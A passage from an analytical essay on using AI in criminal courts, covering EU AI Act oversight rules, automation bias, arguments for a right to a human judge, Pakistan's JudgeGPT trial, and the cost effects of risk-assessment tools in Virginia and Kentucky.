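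The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies court software by how far it can influence the substance of a decision. A program that drafts a judgment is high-risk, even for a small claim, and so is one that picks out precedents and suggests how they apply to the case. Transcribing hearings and assigning cases to judges by specialism and workload are not high-risk. The Commission would also normally exempt a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions she hasn't addressed, provided it doesn't suggest the answers. These classifications may change, since the Commission's guidelines on them were still drafts in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

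Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. The article also names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

Making judges aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because they can know about it and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between suppliers and users. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot reduce a judge's caseload. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that the court has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

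European courts do not have to follow these rules yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Public authorities have a separate deadline for high-risk systems already in use, which the original Act set at August 2030.

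### The English judges' response to Leveson

England and Wales have reached a similar position, mostly through policy. In the second part of his review, Leveson recommended AI "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making", according to Szaniszlo in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*. Leveson also warned against tools that predict future outcomes, because he thought the potential for bias was too great. These tools include risk scores such as COMPAS, so his position is stricter than Wisconsin's.

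The Judiciary of England and Wales responded on 17 July 2026 in its *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*. The judges left policy questions to the government and Parliament and did not answer Leveson's AI proposals one by one. An annex describes what the Criminal Courts Improvement Group, a body of criminal justice agencies chaired by a senior judge, had agreed. The group's members want strong guardrails, transparency and strict rules on confidential data, and accept the principle that AI must "assist – not replace" human decision-making. They are also supporting work on new AI tools to make the courts more productive.

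The annex gives the example of listing, which means deciding when to hear each case. Judges are working with the courts service to explore AI that would help them do this. Ministers had already started trials of a listing tool at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts, as they announced in the UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026). The tool is meant to give staff better information about how long cases will take. A bad estimate could make a defendant wait longer in jail for his trial, but a judge can correct it without having to reconsider anyone's guilt or sentence. Listing is therefore one of the easier places to apply the principle. It is harder to keep a human in charge when the tool's output concerns the question she has to decide.

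### Green's objection

Green argues that policymakers who require human oversight assume people can do the checking, but rarely test this. He reviews research suggesting that people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. Explanations of how the algorithm reached its answer don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong answers more. He also draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes.

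If human review doesn't work, requiring it can do harm by making a poor tool look safe. Green's main example is *Loomis*. The court had serious doubts about COMPAS, but it allowed judges to use the tool because they kept their discretion. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to show to judges at all. He also finds a contradiction in the ruling. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to look at a score that may not change any.

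The court contradicted itself in how it upheld Loomis's own sentence, but the contradiction doesn't extend to everything it allowed. A judge may have good reasons, apart from the risk score, for either a short prison term or strict probation. A low score can then tip her towards probation without being the only support for it. The court also let judges use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which makes sense only if some scores tip the decision in this way.

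Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the people who chose the tool to the person who used it. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. A judge has far more power than a detective to reject a bad tool's output, so holding the judge responsible is fairer. But a judge doesn't usually choose the vendor, set the formula's weights or decide how many cases she must hear in a morning.

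Much of Green's evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from fields other than courts. He also cites an exception, a study of child welfare workers in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. He would require an agency to prove, through experiments with a tool's intended users, that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the tool before anyone used it on a real case.

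### Designing oversight, and paying for it

Defenders of the middle position can accept much of this and reply that oversight fails when institutions design it badly. A court can give judges time, training and real authority, and it can audit the results, but each of these costs money.

The judge's time is the largest expense because the court pays for it in every case. Green mentions a promising technique in which people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. This would make it harder for a judge to adopt the score without thinking, but she would have to do all the work of an ordinary decision and then spend a few more minutes comparing her answer with the tool's.

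Training costs less, but it takes judges away from their cases, and courts have to repeat it when the tools change. The English judiciary supported several of Leveson's general training proposals only if its training college received enough money. The studies Green cites found that training can reduce some forms of automation bias but cannot eliminate it.

Letting judges override the tool costs almost nothing, and most already have that authority. But each judge's overrides can bring back the differences between judges that the tool was supposed to reduce. Some agencies try to limit this by requiring written reasons for every override. That makes agreeing with the tool quicker than disagreeing, which gives busy judges a bad incentive. A court could remove the incentive by requiring reasons for agreement as well, but it would then have to pay for the time judges spend writing those too.

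An audit needs staff to record what the tool recommended, what the judge did and what happened afterwards. Some of this cost is fixed, so a large state can afford it more easily than a small county. Even a state may be slow to do the work. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS in 2012, and four years later nobody had finished testing its accuracy on the state's own population. Testing the judges is harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes effective oversight as hard to check with traditional compliance tests. The most direct test would give judges some wrong recommendations and count how many they catch. A court can't ethically do this to a real defendant, so it would have to pay judges to work through mock files.

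These safeguards could still be worth paying for if they prevented enough wrongful detentions. In Posner's formula, they raise the direct cost, D, but may reduce the expected cost of errors, pL, by more. But ministers who adopt AI to shorten a queue usually want D to fall. If the judge reviews every case fully, the tool saves little of her time. If she saves time by reading less of the file, she may miss the facts that justified leaving her the decision. Supporters who promise both careful review and cheaper judging need evidence that a judge can check a recommendation faster than she could decide the case herself, without missing more of its mistakes. Green believes checking an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

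## The argument for a right to a human judge

People who want judges to use a program but still make the decisions themselves expect judges to improve on the program's results. If a program became as accurate as a judge, that reason for paying a judge would disappear. Supporters of a legal right to a human judge would still want one, because they say a defendant loses something when no person decides his case, even if the outcome is the same.

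Posner's formula leaves out such a loss, because it counts only the direct cost of a decision and the harm from wrong ones. A supporter of the right could add a term:

C = D + pL + H

H is what people lose when no person decides their case, whether the decision is right or wrong. If a program and a judge make equally harmful mistakes equally often, the program has the lower total cost only if it saves more money than H is worth. Sceptics doubt that H is large, and some supporters of a right to a human judge think it is wrong to put a price on H.

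### What the right would cover

People choose every program's data and goal, so a rule that required only human involvement would exclude no program. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the most thorough sceptical treatment of the idea, concludes that the right must mean human judgment after the program has classified a particular person.

In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues for a right to a human judge. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and the UN committee that interprets it allows no exceptions. Satterthwaite reads "tribunal" as requiring access to a human judge. Her reading doesn't bind any state, and the treaty's text doesn't mention machines.

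She also recommends that states never use predictive analytics as a basis for detention. This goes well beyond a right to a human judge, because it would stop both judges and programs from jailing someone because of a risk score.

Weaker versions of the right are common. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed human review of important automated decisions. Many of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines. The GDPR's version is binding law but doesn't apply to criminal investigations, as Huq notes.

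### Two defendants with the same score

Imagine two men, Martin and Joseph, who are the same age and face the same charge with the same criminal record. Each missed a court hearing last year, so the Public Safety Assessment gives them identical scores. Martin missed his because he stayed in bed, while Joseph was in hospital with his daughter, who had stopped breathing that morning. Most judges would treat the men differently if they knew this, but the formula can't, because it doesn't include the reason for a missed hearing.

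The obvious remedy is a better form, which could ask whether a medical emergency caused the absence, and a clerk could check the hospital's letter. Huq prefers this kind of repair to having a judge make an exception for Joseph alone. He argues that if a program's data leave out something relevant, the state should improve the data, which helps everyone in Joseph's position. A judge's exception may even delay the repair by making the faulty program tolerable.

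However, somebody first has to notice the gap. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that individual reviews can help diagnose a faulty system, though he would rely more on audits and tests.

No form can list every good reason for missing court. A defendant may have stayed away because a co-defendant threatened him at the bus stop. A designer could add a blank box and use a language model to read the answers and generate follow-up questions, which would weaken the old objection that an automated system considers only the facts somebody thought to ask for. But someone still has to decide how much the threat should count. A judge has legal authority to make that decision, and a higher court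 can correct her. Leaving it to the model would create a policy that no legislature or court has approved.

The value of Joseph's explanation also depends on what the court is deciding. At a bail hearing, the court needs to know whether he will come back. If his daughter is still ill, he may be more likely than Martin to miss the next hearing, so an accurate program that took her illness into account might raise his risk score. A judge could respond by moving the hearing or letting him attend by video, though a well-designed program could suggest that too. If the court is deciding whether to punish him for the absence, it has to judge how much blame he deserves, which is little or none, and predicting his behaviour more accurately wouldn't help it do so.

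Huq illustrates a related difference with a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. Only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. A court that convicts on statistical evidence like the owner's won't deter crime, because it would convict the same people whatever they had done. Statistics about groups are therefore a better basis for predictions than for findings of guilt.

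Huq still doesn't derive a right from this, partly because he thinks deterrence is the state's interest, not the defendant's. But a man surely has a complaint of his own if a court would have convicted him whatever he did. Huq's stronger reason is that a program can use evidence about the individual and a human can rely on statistics, so the laptop example supports a rule about evidence more than a rule about who decides.

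### Being heard by someone who can change her mind

Joseph can't explain his absence unless somebody tells him that it counts against him and then listens to his answer. American law calls these requirements notice and an opportunity to be heard. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) examined what happened to them when government agencies automated their decisions. People didn't receive meaningful notice, and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was infallible. A human hearing does little to protect people if the official has already decided to trust the computer.

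Citron also argues that the *Mathews* balancing test handles such systems badly. Suppose it costs $200,000 to find out why a program wrongly stops people's payments, and each person affected loses $700. The inquiry looks far too expensive in any one person's case, but if the same fault affects 1,000 people, they lose $700,000 in total and the inquiry is well worth paying for. A court that weighs one claimant's interest at a time may never order it.

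Others value the hearing for its own sake. In a 2025 judgment on judges' use of AI, quoted by Satterthwaite, Pakistan's Supreme Court said that justice draws its legitimacy from the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". On this view, Joseph has a grievance if nobody listens to him, even if the program releases him.

Huq doubts that this interest can support a right. Most defendants take part through a lawyer, so the US Constitution mainly protects their choice of who speaks for them. A human hearing can also be humiliating, because a powerful stranger discusses the defendant's failings in public and may dislike him. He might feel more respected if an impersonal program decided his case. Huq suspects that people want a human judge partly out of habit, and that our children may not share this preference. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a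 Better Decision*, a commentary on his article, also suggests that public preferences may shift towards machines.

These points count against requiring a human hearing for everyone, but not against offering one, since a defendant who preferred the program could waive the right. The difficulty would be making sure that he waived it freely. If a decision from the program came the same day and one from a judge took three weeks, a defendant in jail might choose the program in the hope of getting out sooner, which is also why some jailed defendants plead guilty.

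### Mercy

Mercy differs from accepting an excuse. Joseph did nothing wrong by staying with his daughter, so a judge who overlooks his absence is judging his fault accurately. Martin missed his hearing without an excuse. If the judge fines him less than he deserves because he has just buried his brother, she is showing mercy, since the death has nothing to do with his absence.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, claim that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that mercy can't be automated, even in principle. A programmer could reduce fines for the recently bereaved, but every bereaved defendant would then be entitled to the reduction, and it would be an ordinary sentencing rule. Their claim therefore depends partly on how we define mercy, and Martin may not care whether his smaller fine fits the definition. He has more to lose if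 the programmed rules don't cover his misfortune.

Huq replies that mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it, and that criminal courts show less and less of it. But a person can have a right to ask for mercy without having a right to receive it. In Louisiana, Alonzo Allen could ask the parole board to release him, while the later law denied Calvin Alexander that chance. A defendant who accepts an automatic online conviction in England also gives up the chance to ask a court for leniency.

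### Reasons that the defendant can answer

If a judge tells Joseph that she is keeping him in jail because he ignored a court date, he can tell her about the hospital. She then has to change her mind or explain why the hospital doesn't matter, and a higher court can review her explanation. A score of 4 out of 6 doesn't include a reason he could answer in this way.

Some judges told Satterthwaite that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. But a program can now easily produce text that reads like reasons, so the objection has to be about the connection between the text and the decision. Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals illustrates this, though these are not criminal cases. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would analyse the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a ruling, with the aim of cutting the work from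 three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling, and the state would investigate any disagreement. The claimant would receive reasons, but a referee who had spent five minutes on them might not be able to defend them, and the claimant couldn't be sure that showing them to be wrong would have changed anyone's mind.

Huq thinks critics ask more of programs than of officials. Police stop people in the street, judges rule on evidence and higher courts refuse to hear appeals, often with little or no explanation. A program's designers build their reasons into it before it assesses any defendant, and they can't easily invent new ones afterwards to suit a result. It is fair to criticize human judges for doing that, and the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis may be an example.

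The designers' reasons, however, explain why missed hearings should count in general, not why Joseph's should. Huq points out that nobody has a right to an individual hearing before a legislature passes a law that affects him, so one might treat a formula as a kind of legislation. That comparison is weak because, as Citron points out, programmers inevitably alter the rules when they translate them into code, and the public, elected officials and the courts can't review the changes. A defendant is then subject to a general rule that nobody voted for and that he can't contest in his own case.

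### A judge who could be judged

One argument for a human judge, which defenders of the middle position also make, is that she answers for her decisions. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer a reason to keep her that would hold even if machines became better at the job. They call it role-reversibility, the idea that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A judge can think "there but for the grace of God" about a defendant because she could also lose her freedom, and a program has no freedom to lose. The two would therefore accept robot judges once robots could also be defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury, made up of citizens who could one day be on trial.

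In practice, a well-paid judge may be very unlikely to be charged with petty theft, so role-reversibility describes juries better than it describes her. Role-reversibility also gives a legislator some reason for restraint, since he could be arrested and scored under the formula he voted for. But he votes without seeing any particular defendant, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson care about the act of judging an individual.

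In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves. Human judges may need it, but a system with AI judges might achieve the same ends by other means. For example, if one end is to stop judges from being careless with other people's liberty, the state could test a program for needless severity. This reply works if role-reversibility is a safeguard against bad judging, but it fails if people are simply owed judgment by their equals, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson seem to believe.

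### How the law develops through cases

Suppose that Joseph's judge excuses his absence, the prosecutor appeals, and the higher court upholds the decision. Later judges can then rule that an absence beyond a defendant's control doesn't count. Much of the law in countries such as England and the United States has grown this way, from cases that legislators hadn't imagined. Satterthwaite reports that judges from these systems wonder whether the law would stagnate if AI shaped their decisions, because a program draws on patterns in past cases. Judges from systems based mainly on written codes worry instead that AI would follow precedents, including foreign ones, where it shouldn't.

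In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) predict a broader change in what people want from courts. They contrast equitable justice, in which a judge uses moral discretion in the individual case, with codified justice, which the online law journal Jotwell describes as the routine application of standardised procedures to a set of facts. AI judging would favour codified justice because it is efficient and looks impartial, and people used to codified justice would then want more AI judging. Courts would pay less attention to things hard to record, such as remorse. Legislators might even rewrite the law to suit AI judging, for instance by removing the moral elements from the definition of murder.

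Re and Solow-Niederman expect the greatest effects in areas that include criminal justice and the appeal courts. Within criminal justice, the risk to legal development probably varies a lot. A typical bail decision sets no precedent, so having a program make it would do little direct harm to the law's development. But a higher court can only develop the law through cases that reach it, and if no judge ever hears about the hospital, nobody can appeal over it. Programmers can also revise a formula faster than courts revise a doctrine, if someone tells them what is wrong with it.

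### Short hearings, biased judges and long waits

Most of these arguments describe judging at its best. In a busy bail court, a hearing can last only a few minutes, and Joseph may never get to mention his daughter. Huq regards being ranked so quickly by another person as an indignity in itself. In the formula, H is the loss compared with a hearing in which somebody listens. If nobody listens now, the defendant has already suffered most of that loss, and automation would add little. Preserving today's hearings would therefore not secure what supporters say they value. They can answer that hearings should be longer, but this makes the right more expensive.

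The discretion that lets judges take account of sick children also lets them act on prejudice. Until 2005, American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Some of the new variation may have come from judges fitting sentences more closely to offenders, though Huq doubts it.

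In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that human failings don't by themselves justify turning to machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Machines have biases too. Satterthwaite cites an analysis in which Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk by COMPAS. Bias is therefore a reason to test both judges and programs, but it doesn't settle which should decide.

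The objection from delay is harder to answer, because the same treaty that guarantees a tribunal also guarantees a hearing without unreasonable delay. About a third of the world's prisoners are awaiting trial. For an innocent man among them, a program that released him today might be better than a judge who would listen to him carefully in six months. Satterthwaite takes this objection seriously. She writes that in Brazil, where more than 80 million cases await judgment, many people think a tool that speeds up decisions is worth its risks. She also describes a Nigerian project in which prosecutors scan a paper file and AI drafts an opinion on whether the prisoner could be released before trial. The project aims to cut the time from arrest to release from months to days, using software to help people act sooner rather than to replace them.

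A state could reduce the delay by guaranteeing a judge only to people whom the program decides against. This rule would allow Kentucky's automatic releases but not Louisiana's automatic bars to parole hearings. Huq objects even to this limited right, because people with bad claims would also use it and the reviewer couldn't reliably tell bad claims from good ones.

For example, suppose a program jails 100 people, 10 of them needlessly. Eight of those 10 ask for a judge, and she frees 6. Thirty of the other 90 also ask, and she mistakenly frees 9. The review raises the number of mistakes from 10 to 13, with 6 fewer needless detentions and 9 more mistaken releases. It still reduces the total harm if a needless detention is more than one and a half times as bad as a mistaken release. So review can help overall even when it adds errors, though Huq is right that a sympathetic case like Catherine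 Taylor's doesn't prove that it does.

### Which losses would show up in the data

Researchers could measure some of what supporters fear losing. If courts recorded why people missed hearings, researchers could check whether parents who missed one because of a sick child return more often than others with the same score. If they do, the formula is losing accuracy by ignoring the reason, and a better form would recover some of it. Researchers could also test whether being heard changes how people behave afterwards. Huq cites evidence that people comply more with the law when they feel officials have treated them fairly, though later work has challenged it. Surveys can show whether defendants trust a program less than a human judge. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer.

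A study of accuracy can't measure mercy in the same way, because it has no correct answer to compare the decision with. If a judge spares a man prison out of compassion, the data will show a mistake if he reoffends and a good prediction if he doesn't, even though she wasn't making a prediction. Past cases also can't show whether the law should change, because researchers would be scoring the program against the standards that the change would replace. Whether Joseph was owed an answer from another person is a moral question, and supporters and sceptics could agree on every statistic and still disagree about it.

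Equal accuracy therefore weakens the case for a human judge more at bail than at trial or sentencing. At bail, the court mostly wants a prediction, and a person whom the program releases has little reason to want a judge. Decisions about guilt and punishment involve blame, so mercy and answerable reasons matter more. Even Huq thinks that machines could not plausibly decide many matters that courts now resolve at trial, and that the US right to a jury would probably prevent a program from deciding guilt.

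The size of H is harder to agree on. In the earlier example, a program saved $280 a hearing. If it were as accurate as a human judge, the judge would be worth keeping if the people affected valued her decision at more than $280. Most defendants have little money, so asking what they would pay would repeat the flaw in Baughman's price for freedom. Satterthwaite avoids the calculation by treating access to a human judge as part of an absolute right. But a government that guarantees everyone a judge still has to decide how many judges to pay for, and so how long a defendant in jail will wait to see one.

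## Whether the savings appear

A program that helps judges finish cases faster could save money, because the government might not have to pay for as many judges. A program could also save money by leading judges to send fewer people to jail or prison. Researchers have tested for the first kind of saving in Pakistan, where trial judges received a chatbot, and for the second in Virginia and Kentucky, where judges received risk scores.

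### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales, and about 1.9 million cases were waiting in its district courts in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report on a trial of JudgeGPT, an assistant they built with the country's judiciary. It looks like ChatGPT and runs on an OpenAI model. Before the model answers a question, a search program selects the ten best-matching passages from about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. The answer cites these passages in footnotes so a judge can check them.

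The experiment included 1,559 judges who had volunteered, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first, with 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on how to use it. The second, with 180, received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took the general course without access to JudgeGPT.

The lectures greatly increased how much judges used the tool. Judges taught to use JudgeGPT logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts on average, while those who had access but took only the general course logged in about 10 times and sent about 25.

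Courts also closed more cases in districts where more judges had taken the JudgeGPT lectures. In the median district, where about 20 percent of judges had taken them, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent of what an average district closes. Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 closed cases, from an average of 19, but chance could explain so small a drop. Few errors reach an appeal, so appeal rates are weak evidence of quality. Mehmood and colleagues also had an AI model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model rated the later opinions slightly higher, but chance could explain that difference too.

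The 6.3 percent comes from an earlier random draw, described in *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), and not from comparing the three groups. Pakistan publishes its court statistics by district, not by judge, and the latest figures were for 2024, before the second and third groups had started. In the earlier draw, 979 judges signed up in February 2024. Of these, 487 were randomly chosen to receive the tool and the lectures straight away, and the other 492 had to wait until September. The researchers then checked whether closed cases rose more in 2024 in districts with a larger share of early starters.

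This test is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. A district's share of early starters depended partly on chance and partly on how many of its judges had volunteered, and districts with many volunteers may differ from the rest. The researchers found no such differences in the earlier records, and the result held when they left out one region at a time. But they had only one year of results, an unusual one in which the number of cases closed nationally rose from 3.3 million in 2023 to almost 5 million in 2024. If the estimate is right, the 487 early starters account for about 225,000 of those additional cases. Something else must have caused most of the increase, and if it had a larger effect in districts with many early starters, it may also explain part of the 6.3 percent.

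The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with how little judges used the tool. The estimate implies that each early starter closed about 38 more cases a month, on top of a usual 115. From March to August 2024, when almost nobody else had an account, early starters each held about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT, so each conversation would have had to help close nearly four additional cases. This is possible, because a judge can reuse a good template or a clear explanation of a rule, but it is a reason to doubt that the gain was so large. Another reason is an apparent error in the paper's summary statistics, which list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, although a share cannot exceed 1.

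### What "$38.50 saved" means

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that every dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38.50. They start with ten judges who each close 115 cases a month, or 1,150 together. A judge with the tool closes 153.5, so about 7.5 judges could do the same work, which the researchers round up to eight. Needing two fewer judges, at an average salary of $12,323 a year, saves the court $24,646. Running JudgeGPT for the other eight costs $624, leaving a net saving of $24,022, about 38.5 times the cost of the tool.

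The saving is the salary of judges whom Pakistan would otherwise have had to hire to close the same number of cases. Mehmood and colleagues call it "not an observed fiscal outcome". No court dismissed two judges, and Pakistan did not get this money back. With so many cases waiting, a sensible minister would keep all ten judges to shorten the queue. The public would benefit, but the courts' budget would stay the same or rise by the cost of the software.

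The estimate also depends on the size of the gain. If the tool let a judge close 10 percent more cases instead of 33 percent, the work of ten judges would take 9.1. The researchers round up, so by their method the court would still need ten judges and save nothing. A large court system could combine these fractional savings across courts, but only if it could move judges or cases between them.

The $624 cost figure covers computing, such as servers and the use of OpenAI's model. It leaves out the wages of the people who built JudgeGPT, assembled its library of rulings, maintained it and helped its users. It also leaves out the cost of the lectures, without which judges hardly used the tool. When the researchers roughly tripled the cost per user to allow for some of these expenses, the return fell to $11.80 per dollar, which would still be very good value.

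The savings also depend on judges continuing to use the tool. The number who logged in at least once a month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026, when there were about 1,500 accounts. Some judges may have learned what they needed, and others may have moved to newer commercial chatbots. A judge who stops logging in costs the courts very little, but the courts can't assume she will close a third more cases.

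### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

JudgeGPT assisted judges and had no power to decide a case, but the chat logs show that some judges handed over part of the judging to it. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges wanted information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already settled the legal conclusion and wanted the tool to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, judges gave JudgeGPT the facts and asked it what the right decision was, or had it produce the reasoning or the whole opinion with little guidance.

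One judge, for example, asked the same question he had to answer himself, whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail given that the investigating officer had inserted his name. The log can't show whether the judge adopted the reply, compared it with his own view, or ignored it.

The lectures warned judges to verify the tool's output and shifted its use from open-ended legal questions, where made-up answers are a greater danger, towards editing and summarising. But judges kept delegating work to it. The savings estimate treats every additional closed case as the same kind of gain. The court loses nothing when a judge finishes sooner because JudgeGPT has tidied her prose, but when it has weighed the evidence for her, some of the saving comes from giving up human review. The trial can't separate these two kinds of saving.

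### Virginia's sentencing tool

A year in prison costs far more than the hearing that leads to it, so the larger savings should come from changing who is locked up. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, write that places adopting risk tools often aim explicitly to reduce incarceration.

Virginia officials meant the state's tool to steer low-risk offenders towards shorter jail sentences, probation or drug treatment, according to Bacon's *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*. Stevenson's lecture summary in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021) mentions "explicit instructions" that the tool was supposed to lower prison populations.

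Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, detected no reduction in incarceration and no gain in public safety from algorithmic risk assessment.

In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges did use the scores, giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. If ten low-risk offenders each serve a year less and ten high-risk offenders each serve a year more, the state pays for as many prison years as before. The state could still benefit if keeping riskier people in prison for longer prevented crime, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

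The other part of the explanation is that judges often overrode the tool's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac found systematic patterns in these overrides, which suggests that judges were pursuing aims the tool wasn't designed to serve. For example, a formula that predicts reoffending will usually count youth against an offender, while a judge may think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old. Better predictions wouldn't change the mind of a judge who departed from the recommendation for that reason.

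The overrides reduced the savings Virginia wanted, but the simulation of its tool described earlier suggests that they also prevented some crimes. To work out whether the overrides were worth the money, Virginia would have to put a price on those crimes and on the loss of freedom of the people who went to prison.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. The law favoured releasing people with low or moderate scores without money bail, but judges could still decide otherwise.

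*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the law substantially changed the kind of bail judges set but only slightly raised the share of defendants released before trial. Even this increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. More defendants also missed court or were arrested again while on bail.

Kentucky kept money bail after the reform. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, judges impose it in nearly 60 percent of the state's cases, and crowded local jails are expensive for the counties that run them. A defendant who cannot pay $500 bail stays in jail regardless of his risk score.

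Other information about a defendant can count against him. The Intercept (2020) interviewed Demontez Campbell, whom police had arrested for burglary after what he described as a domestic dispute at his own house in Hardin County. The authorities thought he might flee because he came from Louisville, about an hour away. Where a defendant comes from is not a factor in the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky was using by then, so this worry seems to have come from people rather than the formula.

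Even a lasting increase in releases might have saved the counties less than they hoped. A county that spends $30,000 a year per jail place saves only part of that when one bed is empty, mainly on food and medical care, because it still has to heat the building and pay the guards. Larger savings come when the jail can close a wing, stop paying overtime or cancel an extension. A small increase in releases that fades after a few years is unlikely to let it do any of these.

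The results from Virginia and Kentucky don't rule out that risk tools can reduce detention. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) defends the tools used at the bail stage against critics who suspect that they make detention and racial disparities worse. Neither state's tool caused a net increase in incarceration. But officials who had counted on a large reduction in either state would have been wrong, because they had assumed that judges would follow the tool's recommendations.

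### Why a budget target can discourage review

Suppose a finance ministry expects a risk tool to save $10 million a year by sending fewer people to prison. The figure assumes that judges follow every recommendation to divert an offender. Each time a judge sends such an offender to prison anyway, the state loses part of the expected saving, whether or not the judge had a good reason. An official who has to meet the savings target therefore has a reason to want fewer overrides, including justified ones.

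An official who wants to save money could discourage judges from overriding the tool by requiring written reasons for each override, publishing every judge's override rate, or taking cases away from judges altogether. Kentucky eventually took many low-risk defendants' cases away from judges by making release automatic, the change that Albright studied. The studies don't prove that officials in Kentucky or Virginia pressured judges to save money, because they measured what judges did, not what officials said to them. They support the narrower claim that when a saving depends on following the tool, a judge who departs from it reduces the saving.

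The effect of overrides on spending also depends on their direction. In Virginia and Kentucky, the overrides that cost money were those in which judges locked up defendants despite the tool's recommendation against it. Defendants with low risk scores would have benefited from a rule requiring judges to follow the tool's recommendations. If a tool instead recommends detention more often than judges would order it, overrides reduce the number of jail places needed, and officials with a budget target have a reason to welcome them.

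Some overrides do not deserve protection from this pressure. *Judging Risk*, an article about how judges use these tools, describes a lawsuit over the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas. Judges there had departed from the pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time, which filled jail cells with little benefit to defendants. A federal judge found their decisions arbitrary in practice and the system unconstitutional, and an appeals court agreed.

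Any saving from a tool such as JudgeGPT comes from judges spending less time on cases, whether or not they accept its advice. This puts pressure on them to spend less time checking. A judge who reads the whole file reduces the saving by the same amount whether they agree with the draft or reject it.

### How many mistakes cancel a saving

An invented example shows how quickly mistakes can use up the savings from shorter reviews. Suppose that a bail court holds 10,000 hearings a year. Each lasts 10 minutes, and the judge, lawyers and staff together cost $5 a minute:

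10,000 × 10 × $5 = $500,000

The court then buys a tool that recommends release or detention, and the judge spends 2 minutes reviewing each recommendation:

10,000 × 2 × $5 = $100,000

The court saves $400,000. Now suppose that the shorter reviews lead to some wrongful detentions that a full hearing would have prevented, and that each costs $3,000 in jail spending alone:

$400,000 ÷ $3,000 = 133.3

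So 134 additional wrongful detentions a year cancel the saving. That is 1.34 percent of the cases, or about one in every 75.

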